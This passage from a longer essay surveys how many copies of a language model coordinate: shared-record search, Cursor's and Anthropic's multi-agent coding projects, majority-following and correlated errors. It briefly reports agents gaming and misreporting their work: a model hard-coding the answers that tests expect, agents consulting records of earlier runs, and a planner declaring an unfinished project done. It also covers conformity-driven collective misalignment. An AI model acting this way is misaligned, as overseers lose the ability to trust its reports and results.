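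In one run, a passage in Docker's documentation said that an installer had shrunk from 960 megabytes to 400, and an altered passage gave the new size as 720. One agent read the original passage and noted its figures in the shared record at step 2. At step 218, another agent read the altered passage, searched the record for the passage's wording, and got the old note as the first result. It then reported the contradiction, which an agent working alone had missed. The fact moved from one agent's context to the other's without either agent knowing that the other would need it.

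With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, going from one agent to 16 raised the score from 38.1% to 65.3% on web research, from 24.0% to 56.0% on proofs, and from 4.1% to 29.4% on contradictions. By 128 agents, the score on proofs had levelled off just below 60%, but the score on contradictions had risen at every doubling and reached 50.9%. Two rival systems, all-to-all debate and DeLM (in which agents write to a shared text that all of them read in full), never scored above 7% on contradictions.

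Debate also used many tokens. On web research, it used 5.6 million per question with two agents and 48.5 million with 16, while its accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. Eight ScaleMAS agents reached 60.0% with about 20 million tokens. The accuracy gap depends partly on the model. With the much stronger Claude-5-Sonnet and about 3.5 million tokens for each group, eight ScaleMAS agents scored 79.8% and eight debating agents 73.0%, so a capable model works far better with a large number of messages.

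Two tests show where the improvement comes from. Qi and colleagues first let each of four agents read only its own messages. This lowered the score on web research from 55.1% to 46.8%, and removing the record lowered it to 38.0%. Roughly half the benefit therefore came from keeping good notes, which a lone agent could also do, and half from reading what others had written. They then removed the citation weight from the ranking. With eight agents, the score fell from 60.0% to 40.8% on web research and from 23.1% to 9.7% on contradictions. Search by wording alone did no better than showing the matching messages in random order.

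How often a message is cited seems to be a fair guide to its quality. Qi and colleagues sorted the messages in each web-research run by how often other messages cited them. Of the most-cited fifth, 85% had contributed to a correct answer, directly or through other messages, compared with 29% of the least-cited fifth. The comparison is partly circular, because they traced contributions through the same citations. But messages that named a document with genuine evidence also received about twice as many citations from other agents as messages that named another document.

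The scoring was generous, though. On web research, proofs and software repair, a group got credit if any one of its agents submitted a correct answer. In practice, someone has to pick that answer out of 16 or 128. A compiler can do this for proofs, but most questions have no such check. On the contradictions task, false alarms were not penalized. In software repair, every agent worked on its own copy of the program, so the agents could not interfere with one another. In all these tasks, the agents' results could be added together, like the readings of Brooks and Flynn's gnat robots, and the agents never had to take compatible actions.

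The groups also kept working when members were absent. Qi and colleagues made agents miss steps at random. When each agent missed four steps in five on average, a group of eight still solved 22.0% of the proofs, while a single agent solved 2.0%. In a system with a coordinator, absences of one step in five cut the score by more than half. A spare coordinator might have reduced that loss, but a ScaleMAS group doesn't need one, because no agent waits for any other and an absent agent's messages stay in the record. Adding an eighth agent that failed at every step to a group of seven healthy ones left the score unchanged at 19.4%.

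### A thousand agents that read

Suppose each agent in a group has one message to share per round. If *n* agents all address one another, they send *n*(*n* − 1) messages. If each instead makes one search that returns at most *k* messages, they receive at most *nk*. With *k* = 10, the totals are:

| Agents | All to all | One bounded search each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 11 | 110 | 110 |
| 128 | 16,256 | 1,280 |
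| 1,000 | 999,000 | 10,000 |

Bounded reading does not reduce traffic in teams of fewer than 11 agents, so Kim and colleagues' usual team of three was far too small to benefit from it. With a thousand agents, it removes 99% of the traffic.

Most of the work in an all-to-all exchange is reading. If messages are 256 tokens long, each of a thousand agents has to read about 256,000 tokens per round, or 2,560 if it reads only ten messages. Posting each message once on a common board does not help if every agent then reads the whole board. The agents write only a thousand messages but together still read 999,000, which is why DeLM did no better than debate on contradictions. Computer scientists have built systems around such boards for decades, but their programs could scan a growing board with little computation, whereas reading accounts for most of a language model's computation.

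Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many separate attempts at a problem would cost as much as one debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds:

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*,

where *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to the question it reads. If *r* is one half, a debate of two rounds among a thousand copies costs as much as 501,500 separate attempts. It is hard to imagine a question for which the debate would be the better purchase.

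With bounded reading, each agent in the thousand-agent example sees only about 1% of what the others wrote that round. This is harmless if each agent needs only a few of the messages and the search can find them, so good ranking matters more as the group grows. Bounded reading would not work for the puzzle about whether the number of ones is odd or even, because an agent that misses a single message has no idea of the answer.

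### Which costs come from decentralization

The burden of reading grows mainly because agents send everything to everybody. Kim and colleagues' curve implies that eight agents would take about 15 times as many turns in total as one. Eight ScaleMAS agents on web research took only 5.4 times as many as one, because agents that found a result in the shared record did not have to work it out again. The tasks and models differ, so the two figures can't be compared precisely, but they show that the number of turns can grow more slowly than the group even without a coordinator. Using a coordinator doesn't remove the reading problem, because a thousand workers would send a thousand reports to a single context.

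The Minecraft losses have a different cause, since teams with a coordinator did worse there (−50.3%) than decentralized ones (−41.5%). Both lost because they divided a job that one agent could do better in sequence. ScaleMAS might avoid this because it does not assign pieces and lets any agent attempt the whole task, but nobody has yet tried it on a task like that.

Agent teams seem to check their work less well without a coordinator. Among Kim and colleagues' teams, error amplification was 7.8 without a coordinator and 4.4 with one, and misunderstandings or clashes between agents made up 3.2% and 1.8% of errors, respectively. In ScaleMAS, too, a claim is checked only if an agent decides to check it. In one run, all four agents pursued the wrong actor until one of them looked at a clue that nobody had verified. The citation weight doesn't show whether a message is true, because it records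 only that agents have used it.

Each copy can therefore take in a small selection of what the others share, chosen by the copy itself. This is a workable middle ground between sharing everything, which makes the copies in effect one planner, and sharing too little to act together. It is a better answer to the third question, how one copy's knowledge reaches the others, than anything in the robot swarms or the driverless fleet, but it does not produce a joint decision.

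*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) tests mixtures of central and decentralized coordination, and its results suggest where a central coordinator is still useful. It compares 15 settings on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, a coordinator handles the whole task. At 1, the task goes to a network of agents that decide among themselves whether to do a piece of work, split it or pass it on. In between, a program first splits the task, then sends each piece at random to either the coordinator or the network, with probabilities that depend on the setting. All five agents run on the same model.

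An intermediate setting scored best in five of six cases. On competition mathematics, for example, the coordinator alone scored 61.9%, the network alone 48.1%, and the best mixture 66.7%. Peng and colleagues warn that this does not prove mixing helps. In one of the five cases, the best setting sent every piece to the network, and in another it sent nearly every piece to the coordinator. In all of those settings, the task had been split beforehand.

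Their figures for the lowest two settings support this reading. At both 0 and 0.0001, practically all the work goes to the same coordinator, but the program splits the task first only at 0.0001. Between 0 and 0.0001, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 75.0% on a set of reasoning puzzles and from 66.2% to 82.4% on a set of exam questions, but fell slightly on competition mathematics, from 61.9% to 60.0%. Dividing a task well can therefore matter more than who carries out the pieces. The TERMES robots were similar, in that their compiler did the hard reasoning before any robot moved. Full decentralization clearly won only on the reasoning puzzles, where the network scored 95.3% after practice on similar puzzles.

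Accuracy also varied more between repeated runs when the program handed out broad subtasks than when it handed out small, narrowly defined ones. This was true in all six cases, and in one the variance was four times as large. Peng and colleagues think a broader subtask leaves more choices to the agents that receive it, so small differences early in a run have more chances to grow.

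## Copies of one model writing one program

In Qi and colleagues' software-repair test, each agent had a separate copy of the program, so no agent could interfere with another's work. Developers who want many agents to write one large program can't avoid interference this way, because the pieces eventually have to work together, and a change in one file can break code in a hundred others.

Most such projects use the same methods as human programmers. A *version control* system, usually Git, stores the official text of the program and a history of its changes. Each agent edits a private copy and sends its changes back as a *commit*. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a *merge conflict*, and someone has to combine the two versions. Automatic *tests* run the program on known inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

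### Twenty agents with the output of three

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents to build a web browser and published its account in January 2026. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor began with a decentralized arrangement because planning ahead seemed too rigid, as the right way to divide a large project isn't obvious at the start. All the agents had equal status. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice there.

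A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from taking the same task. An agent had to acquire the lock before changing the file, and the others had to wait until the agent released it. But some agents held the lock too long or did not release it at all. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without it. Even when the lock worked correctly, 20 agents did only as much work as two or three would have.

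Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The code kept changing for long periods without progress because no agent took responsibility for a hard problem from beginning to end. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy. Each agent's choice made sense from its own position, since a small edit rarely conflicts with other work, while redesigning a central component conflicts with everyone's. Copies of one model probably also share the same caution, so none is unusually willing to take on a hard task.

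The next design failed in the opposite way. One agent planned the whole approach in advance, and another handed out the pieces to workers. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this system moved at the speed of its slowest worker and adjusted poorly when new problems came up. Cursor then gave the planning and the supervision to a single agent, which had so many duties that it paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished when it wasn't.

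In the design that lasted, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. When it can split off part of the work, it creates a subplanner for that part, and the subplanner can do the same. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that set the task, including any concerns or surprises. The planner can then change its plans. Planners therefore learn about local discoveries from short summaries and don't have to follow every detail.

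The system ran for about a week, wrote more than a million lines of code, and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

The root planner decides what needs doing without knowing which worker will do it, and the worker with the code in front of it decides how. The many-copies reply holds for decisions about how to do the work, but fails for choosing and dividing up goals, which the equal agents did badly.

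### Paying for consistency

Cursor at first required every commit to be free of errors, so a single typo could stop the whole system. Many agents left their own tasks to fix the same mistake and interfered with one another's repairs. Cursor had also appointed an "integrator" agent to check and merge all the work, which created a bottleneck for hundreds of workers.

Cursor dropped both requirements. Workers now merge their own changes, and the system tolerates a small, steady number of errors because another agent is expected to fix them soon. Lin suggests a final clean-up before release. Cursor faced Gilbert and Lynch's choice between consistent answers and prompt ones, and chose prompt ones. This was acceptable because a half-built browser harms nobody when it breaks and any change can be undone.

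The agents also competed for hardware. Hundreds of them were compiling the program on one machine, and their disk reads and writes slowed them all down, a problem no agent could have seen from its own task.

### Sixteen copies and no coordinator

Anthropic's compiler project used equal agents and got much further with them. A compiler translates a program's text into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for C in February 2026. They had no coordinator and could communicate only through files in the project.

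A copy claimed a task by writing a small text file, named after the task, in a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and the copy that made it had to choose another task. After finishing, the copy merged the others' changes with its own, sent in the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the copies could resolve them. A new session then began with an empty context, and the copy had to work out the state of the project from notes left in earlier sessions.

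Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies wrote a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000. It could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The locks may partly explain the difference from Cursor's first attempt. Cursor had one lock on the entire task list, so an agent claiming any task held up all the others, while Carlini had a separate lock for each task. The tests probably mattered too. Compilers have large existing test suites, and each failing test is a task with a clear end, so the copies could mostly pick the next obvious problem without needing a planner to invent one. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the copies' working environment. But the two projects also used different models, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each factor mattered.

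Tests can also divide work when each agent runs a different sample of them. Because running the whole suite took hours, Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of it. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell whether its latest change had broken anything, but different agents got different samples. Sixteen independent samples of 10% together cover about 81% of the tests, without any coordination between the agents.

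### The fault that all sixteen met

When nearly all the tests passed, each copy moved on to compiling a different existing program, such as the database SQLite. Then they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it was one giant task, so the copies couldn't divide the work by claiming separate tasks. Sixteen copies were no more useful than one, because every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

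Carlini divided the work again with the help of GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly:

1. A test program chose a random set of kernel files for Claude's compiler and gave the rest, which was most of the kernel, to GCC.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the test program gave some of those files to GCC as well and tried again, which narrowed down the location of the fault.

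Each copy had a different set of files, so the copies met different bugs and could work in parallel again. If exactly one of 1,000 files is causing the failure, repeatedly halving the set of suspect files finds it in about ten builds.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Carlini needed another technique to find them, probably because random division rarely gives both files to Claude's compiler. If the compiler gets a random 5% of the files, it compiles any given file in one build in 20, but it compiles both of two given files in only about one in 400. Random division is therefore much better at finding faults within one piece than faults in how the pieces fit together.

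GCC made this possible by supplying a correct version of everything outside an agent's own part, so any failure had to come from that part. Most new projects have no such reference. It existed here only because people had already written a good C compiler.

The project also reached limits that more copies didn't remove. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, even after Carlini added stricter checks on each commit. The compiler still needed GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on some processors, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimizations off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed but thought that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates the implementation.

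### Whether stronger models need less structure

Two much larger projects in the second half of 2026 allow a rough before-and-after comparison. Both produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in 1995. The agents had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

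Anthropic reported in September that early attempts at the first project failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes as a single tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on, and each proof had its own file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same text.

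*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second project that did not use Prove2Me. One agent acted as lead and 999 as helpers. They had Git and an ordinary shared database, which they used to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
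| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Human direction during the work | Occasional instructions | Automatic reminders of the time left |

The second team had a considerable head start. It received a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. The list already divided some of the work that the first team had needed the tree to divide. The newer model managed without a purpose-built platform, but it still had a lead, a shared record and an automatic checker, and the run doesn't show whether it could have managed without any of them.

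Comparing systems that use the same models is a fairer test of structure. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) compared Cursor's old system with a new one by having both rebuild SQLite from 835 pages of documentation. Cursor graded the results on tests the agents didn't know about. Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests after four hours, while the old one passed 11% to 77%.

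The gap was widest in the runs where Grok 4.5 did all the work. The old system produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, about one for every commit, and Cursor had to pause it. The new system produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on a single file. Planners with no information about one another also built the same thing several times, so the program had 54 major components, including three for the same database language, compared with nine in the new run.

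Git can't detect this kind of duplication, because two versions of one idea in separate files don't cause a merge conflict. To address this, Cursor had agents record design decisions in shared documents, according to The Decoder. Code that depends on a decision refers to the document, and compiling the program automatically checks that reference. This makes the decision harder to overlook, though it can't show that the decision was wise.

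A strong model can succeed in a bad arrangement, but it may write far more code than necessary. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Good planning also made cheaper workers good enough. The four combinations of planner and worker reached similar quality in the new system, but their costs ranged from $1,339 with a strong planner and cheap workers to $10,565 with one strong model in both roles. Kim and colleagues found strong workers slightly more valuable than a strong coordinator, but they tested web searches, where a planner can't decide as much in advance.

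Newer models are also better at merging their work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. The older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes and merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while doing much of its work in shared files. Telling the agents to take fixed roles, or to obey one of them as chief executive, made little difference.

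So people now have to build less of the structure themselves, but large projects still need it. Companies have also begun to sell it ready-made. Google (2026) reported in May that 93 agents, working in fixed roles under a coordinator, had built a basic operating system for $916.92 on its coding platform, Antigravity. By November, Antigravity also offered a looser arrangement. According to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, named agents split up a task and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work.

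### Work that no test can check

The developer kiankyars (2026), who ran a small swarm of agents in February, wrote that the idea was to "force coordination with: git, lock files, tests, and merge discipline". With these tools, the agents coordinate through what they are building, as the TERMES robots do, and need to tell one another much less. Even among a thousand agents, each one only needs to know whether anyone has claimed its task, whether its change conflicts with the official version, and whether the program still passes the tests.

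This works because a computer can check software quickly and cheaply, though only for the properties written into the check. Carlini warned that unless the tests are nearly perfect, Claude will solve the wrong problem. Agents may also fake success. Google found that a model facing a hard task might write code that simply returns the answer a test expects, so it assigned one agent to look for this. Google's agents had once finished the operating system suspiciously fast because they were consulting records of earlier runs. It is much harder to get a false proof past Lean, but Lean doesn't check whether a proof is longer than it needs to be.

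Anthropic's games had no automatic check of their quality, and all of them were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to human players and had incomprehensible interfaces. Version control can make many contributions compatible without making the program good, and even the groups that merged their work smoothly made bad games. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste, which would presumably limit a lone agent too.

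Some of the method carries over to business. A shared database can reject a purchase that would exceed the company's limit, much as Git rejects a second claim to a task. But it may take months to find out whether a supplier is reliable, and nobody can rerun those months with a different supplier.

A firm could also imitate the GCC method by leaving most of its branches to experienced managers and giving a few to copies. If profits fell only in those few, the copies would probably be at fault. But each trial would take three months, and bad weather or a new competitor could also lower profits in those branches. The firm also couldn't be as relaxed about errors as Cursor was, because it can't undo a signed lease the way a programmer undoes a commit.

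In the coding projects, as in Kim and colleagues' tasks, every agent can open every file, so the projects are better evidence about the effort needed to keep the agents' work consistent than about the value of local knowledge.

Where no test exists, developers can have the copies check one another. Anthropic did this when 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent then decided which flaws were real and new. But a reviewer with the same weights as the agent it reviews may overlook the same mistakes.

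## A thousand agents reaching agreement, and the errors that copies share

Tests and version control settle most disputes between coding agents, but the copies can't use them to choose which of a thousand proposed bridges to build. The simplest way for the copies to decide is for each to see what the others have chosen and follow the majority. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) measured how strongly language models do this without being told to, and how large a group can get before it stops working. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

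### How a group settles on one option

The agents choose between two meaningless letters, such as k and z, and half of them start with each. A program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents' current choices, and prompts it to choose a letter. It repeats this until each agent has chosen about ten times. The agents remember nothing from earlier turns, gain nothing by agreeing, and have no instruction to agree. Meaningful options would bias the result, because models strongly prefer "yes" to "no". The program also swaps the two letters at random to cancel out any slight preference for one of them.

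Let *N*₊ and *N*₋ be the numbers of agents that support the first and the second option, and *N* the size of the group. The group's average opinion is *m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋)/*N*, which is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for a unanimous group. For nine of the ten models tested, from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, the probability that an agent picks the first option is close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1],

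where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. An agent with *β* = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large *β* always joins the larger side. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet in which each atom tends to line up with the rest.

A small lead grows only if *β* is greater than 1. Suppose 55% of the agents support the first option, so *m* = 0.1. With *β* = 1.5, the next agent picks that option with probability 57.4%, which is more than 55%, so the lead tends to grow. It stops growing where *m* = tanh(*βm*). For *β* = 1.5, this is at about *m* = 0.86, with 93% of the agents on one side. With *β* = 0.8, the next agent picks the leading option with probability only 54%, so the lead shrinks and the group hovers around an even split.

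A group of a thousand at *m* = 0.86 still has about 70 dissenters. It becomes unanimous within a reasonable time only if *β* is above about ½ ln *N*. When nearly everyone agrees, each agent picks the other option with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*), so the group has about *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) dissenters at any moment. At *β* = ½ ln *N* that comes to one dissenter, which soon switches by chance. Fifty agents therefore need a *β* of about 2.0, and a thousand need about 3.5. The time to reach unanimity grows logarithmically with the group's size above this threshold and exponentially below it.

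In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

### Why some large groups fail

For most of the models, *β* falls as the group grows, so each has a critical size beyond which unanimity becomes very unlikely. The more capable models had larger critical sizes, and the best exceeded the limit that anthropologists often give for an informal human group, a couple of hundred people. But all ten models date from 2023 and the first half of 2024. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with the same prompt on six models, some of them much newer.

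| Model | Critical size, De Marzo and colleagues | Critical size, Itkin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Itkin: Llama 3.3 70B) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | no limit |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | no limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | no limit |

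The two columns measure different things. De Marzo and colleagues ask when a group stops becoming unanimous, while Itkin asks when it stops forming any lasting majority, which happens at *β* = 1. Itkin's method also overestimates *β* in small groups. So "no limit" does not always mean unanimity. Itkin measured a steady *β* of about 1.9 for DeepSeek-chat, and by the formula a thousand such agents would settle with about 27 dissenters. That many dissenters would be harmless if the group were choosing a file format but disastrous at the two doors, where one mistaken agent triggers the penalty.

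Itkin attributes the limit to how well an agent perceives a weak majority. All the models recognized a majority of 75% to 25% at every group size. A lead of 510 to 490 is much harder to spot in a list of a thousand letters, and an agent has to spot the majority to follow it. When Itkin put the two totals in the prompt, GPT-4o's *β* no longer fell as the group grew.

De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation and doubted it, because their models could count. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to follow the majority even in groups of 20, yet it correctly named the more common letter in 80% of nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Another test by Itkin may reconcile the two findings. When he asked GPT-4o only which option was more common, rather than which it supported, its performance didn't decline as the list got longer. The model can apparently compare the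 two sides when asked to, but doesn't do so reliably when asked for its opinion.

Either way, a shared record with a running tally is an easy remedy, because each of a thousand agents can read two numbers instead of 999 separate choices. The copies also reach agreement more easily because they are alike. Suppose 800 of the thousand copies on the riverbank independently come up with the same bridge because they have the same weights. An agent with *β* = 3 that sees a tally of 800 to 200 picks the leading design 97% of the time, so the group is close to agreement after each agent reads the tally once.

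Agents can even agree without information about the whole group. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two agents at a time each choose one of two words and score points if they match. Each agent remembers only its own last five encounters, yet nearly all the groups ended up using a single word. Copies can therefore agree on a common rule without a central planner to choose it, which is part of what the many-copies reply was missing.

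### Agreement without correctness

The majority-force law has no term for which option is better. In the original experiment neither option was better, so the agents could only succeed or fail at agreeing. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that De Marzo warns groups of individually aligned agents can become collectively misaligned "purely through conformity".

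The evidence for this is in De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, which repeats the experiment with a hundred pairs of real opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". Models do have preferences between these, so the law needs a second number, the bias *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

A positive *h* favours the first option. If agents have *β* = 3 and *h* = 0.4, each would pick the first option 92% of the time in an evenly divided group. But if most of the group already supports the second option, the formula has another stable solution at about *m* = −0.91. There, more than 95% of the agents support an option that each would pick only 8% of the time in an evenly divided group. The group can stay there for a very long time, because each agent sees an overwhelming majority and usually joins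 it.

A group gets stuck like this only if its bias is small enough relative to its majority force and it starts far enough on the wrong side. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the first condition for the open model Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. One exception was renewable energy, which Gemma's agents returned to from any starting point. "Misaligned" here means only that the group opposes its own usual preference when choosing between two short phrases, and nothing depended on the choice. More capable models tend to follow the majority more closely, which is worrying because the strong majority force that lets a thousand agents agree also makes it harder for them to leave a bad agreement.

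Models can also conform to a majority that is plainly wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a related experiment in which models had to say which of two lines matched a third in length. They were always right when they answered alone. When the prompt said that a group of other participants had chosen the wrong line, the models began to choose it too, and they did so more often when the group was described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

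Testing single copies may not reveal what a thousand will do. In the word-matching game, single agents from four models had nearly the same slight preference between "her" and "his". Yet for two of the models, groups settled on "her", and for the other two, groups settled on "his". With some other pairs of words, groups settled on the word that a single agent was less likely to choose. Flint and colleagues found that small groups were unpredictable, but that groups above a certain size always settled on the same word if they reached agreement. A developer could find out which word by simulating the whole group beforehand.

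Conformity does the most damage when agents see the others' choices before judging for themselves. A network of copies can avoid some of this by collecting private judgements before using the tally, though private judgements help only if they differ. The debate results in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper also support collecting them first.

### How many judgements a thousand copies make

Suppose *n* agents estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, one agent's error gives no information about another's, and if it is 1, all the agents make the same error. The average of the *n* estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

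*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. This is the effective number of judgements. A thousand copies with *ρ* = 0.5 count as 1,000/500.5, or about two. However large the group, the number never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation *ρ* | 10 copies count as | 1,000 copies count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

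Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a pair of agents, makes a thousand agents worth fewer than a hundred independent ones. The earlier calculation in which eleven reports about the tiger were almost certain to be right assumed independent errors. With *ρ* = 0.5, those eleven reports would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

Researchers have mostly measured how errors correlate between different models, which should be less alike than copies of one model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected fewer than one for independent judges. When the nine agreed unanimously,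 they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges. The majority vote was 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

The right answer in that test was whatever most of a hundred people had chosen, and many of the sentences were ambiguous. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be a reading that models have in common and most people don't share. But the pattern also appears where the answers are more clear-cut:

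- On multiple-choice exam questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
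- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average error correlation of 0.77 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Models from the same family are more alike. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product data for online shops. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. No two judges were identical copies, whose correlation is probably higher.

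The effective number also depends on what the group is used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as about two when the task was to choose the right label. When the task was to reproduce the spread of people's opinions across the labels, they counted as between 2.3 and 3.75 people. Li, Yu and Li also found that replacing one or two of the strongest models in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones could make the panel slightly more accurate.

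A thousand copies can still be useful when a reliable test can pick out a correct answer. For 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. Looking up the statute could identify that answer even though a vote couldn't.

Correlated errors matter even when the copies never vote. Suppose a thousand purchasing copies each order about ten pallets, and each order is typically off by three. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the company's total is typically off by 3 × √1,000, or about 95 pallets. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, each order is still typically off by three, but the typical error in the total is about 2,120 pallets, more than a fifth of everything ordered. Waymo's fleet-wide faults were correlated errors of this kind.

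### Whether different surroundings make copies differ

A defender of the many-copies reply can object that these measurements are unfair because every model received the same question and evidence. Copies in a thousand warehouses would have different evidence, so they would reach different conclusions even though they reason alike.

Changing only the wording of a question does not help much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended questions. They scored the answers' similarity on a scale where unrelated texts get 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

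Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these scores exaggerate the sameness. Two answers to the same question typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas are completely different, because they are about the same thing. There is also no human baseline, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. But some of the effect remained in their own test of 15 newer models, where 80.5% of the metaphors about time still included a river. Asking the models to avoid clichés or to write as a poet made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

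Different instructions can still make a vote more accurate. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave agents different personas without changing the models they ran on. On school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a vote among eight agents from 90.5% to 93.7%, and of a debate from 75.4% to 85.7%. The models were small. Larger changes, such as mixing different models, helped more. In SynthAVE, too, a new prompt added little compared with a new model family.

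These experiments varied the instructions but left the facts the same, so they don't fully answer the objection. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) provides a way to calculate what different facts would add. It divides a copy's error into two parts: the error in its source, with variance *σ*², and the error the copy makes in reading that source, with variance *ν*². The reading errors of different copies have a correlation of *γ*, because the copies run on the same model. If all of them use the same source, the correlation between their total errors is

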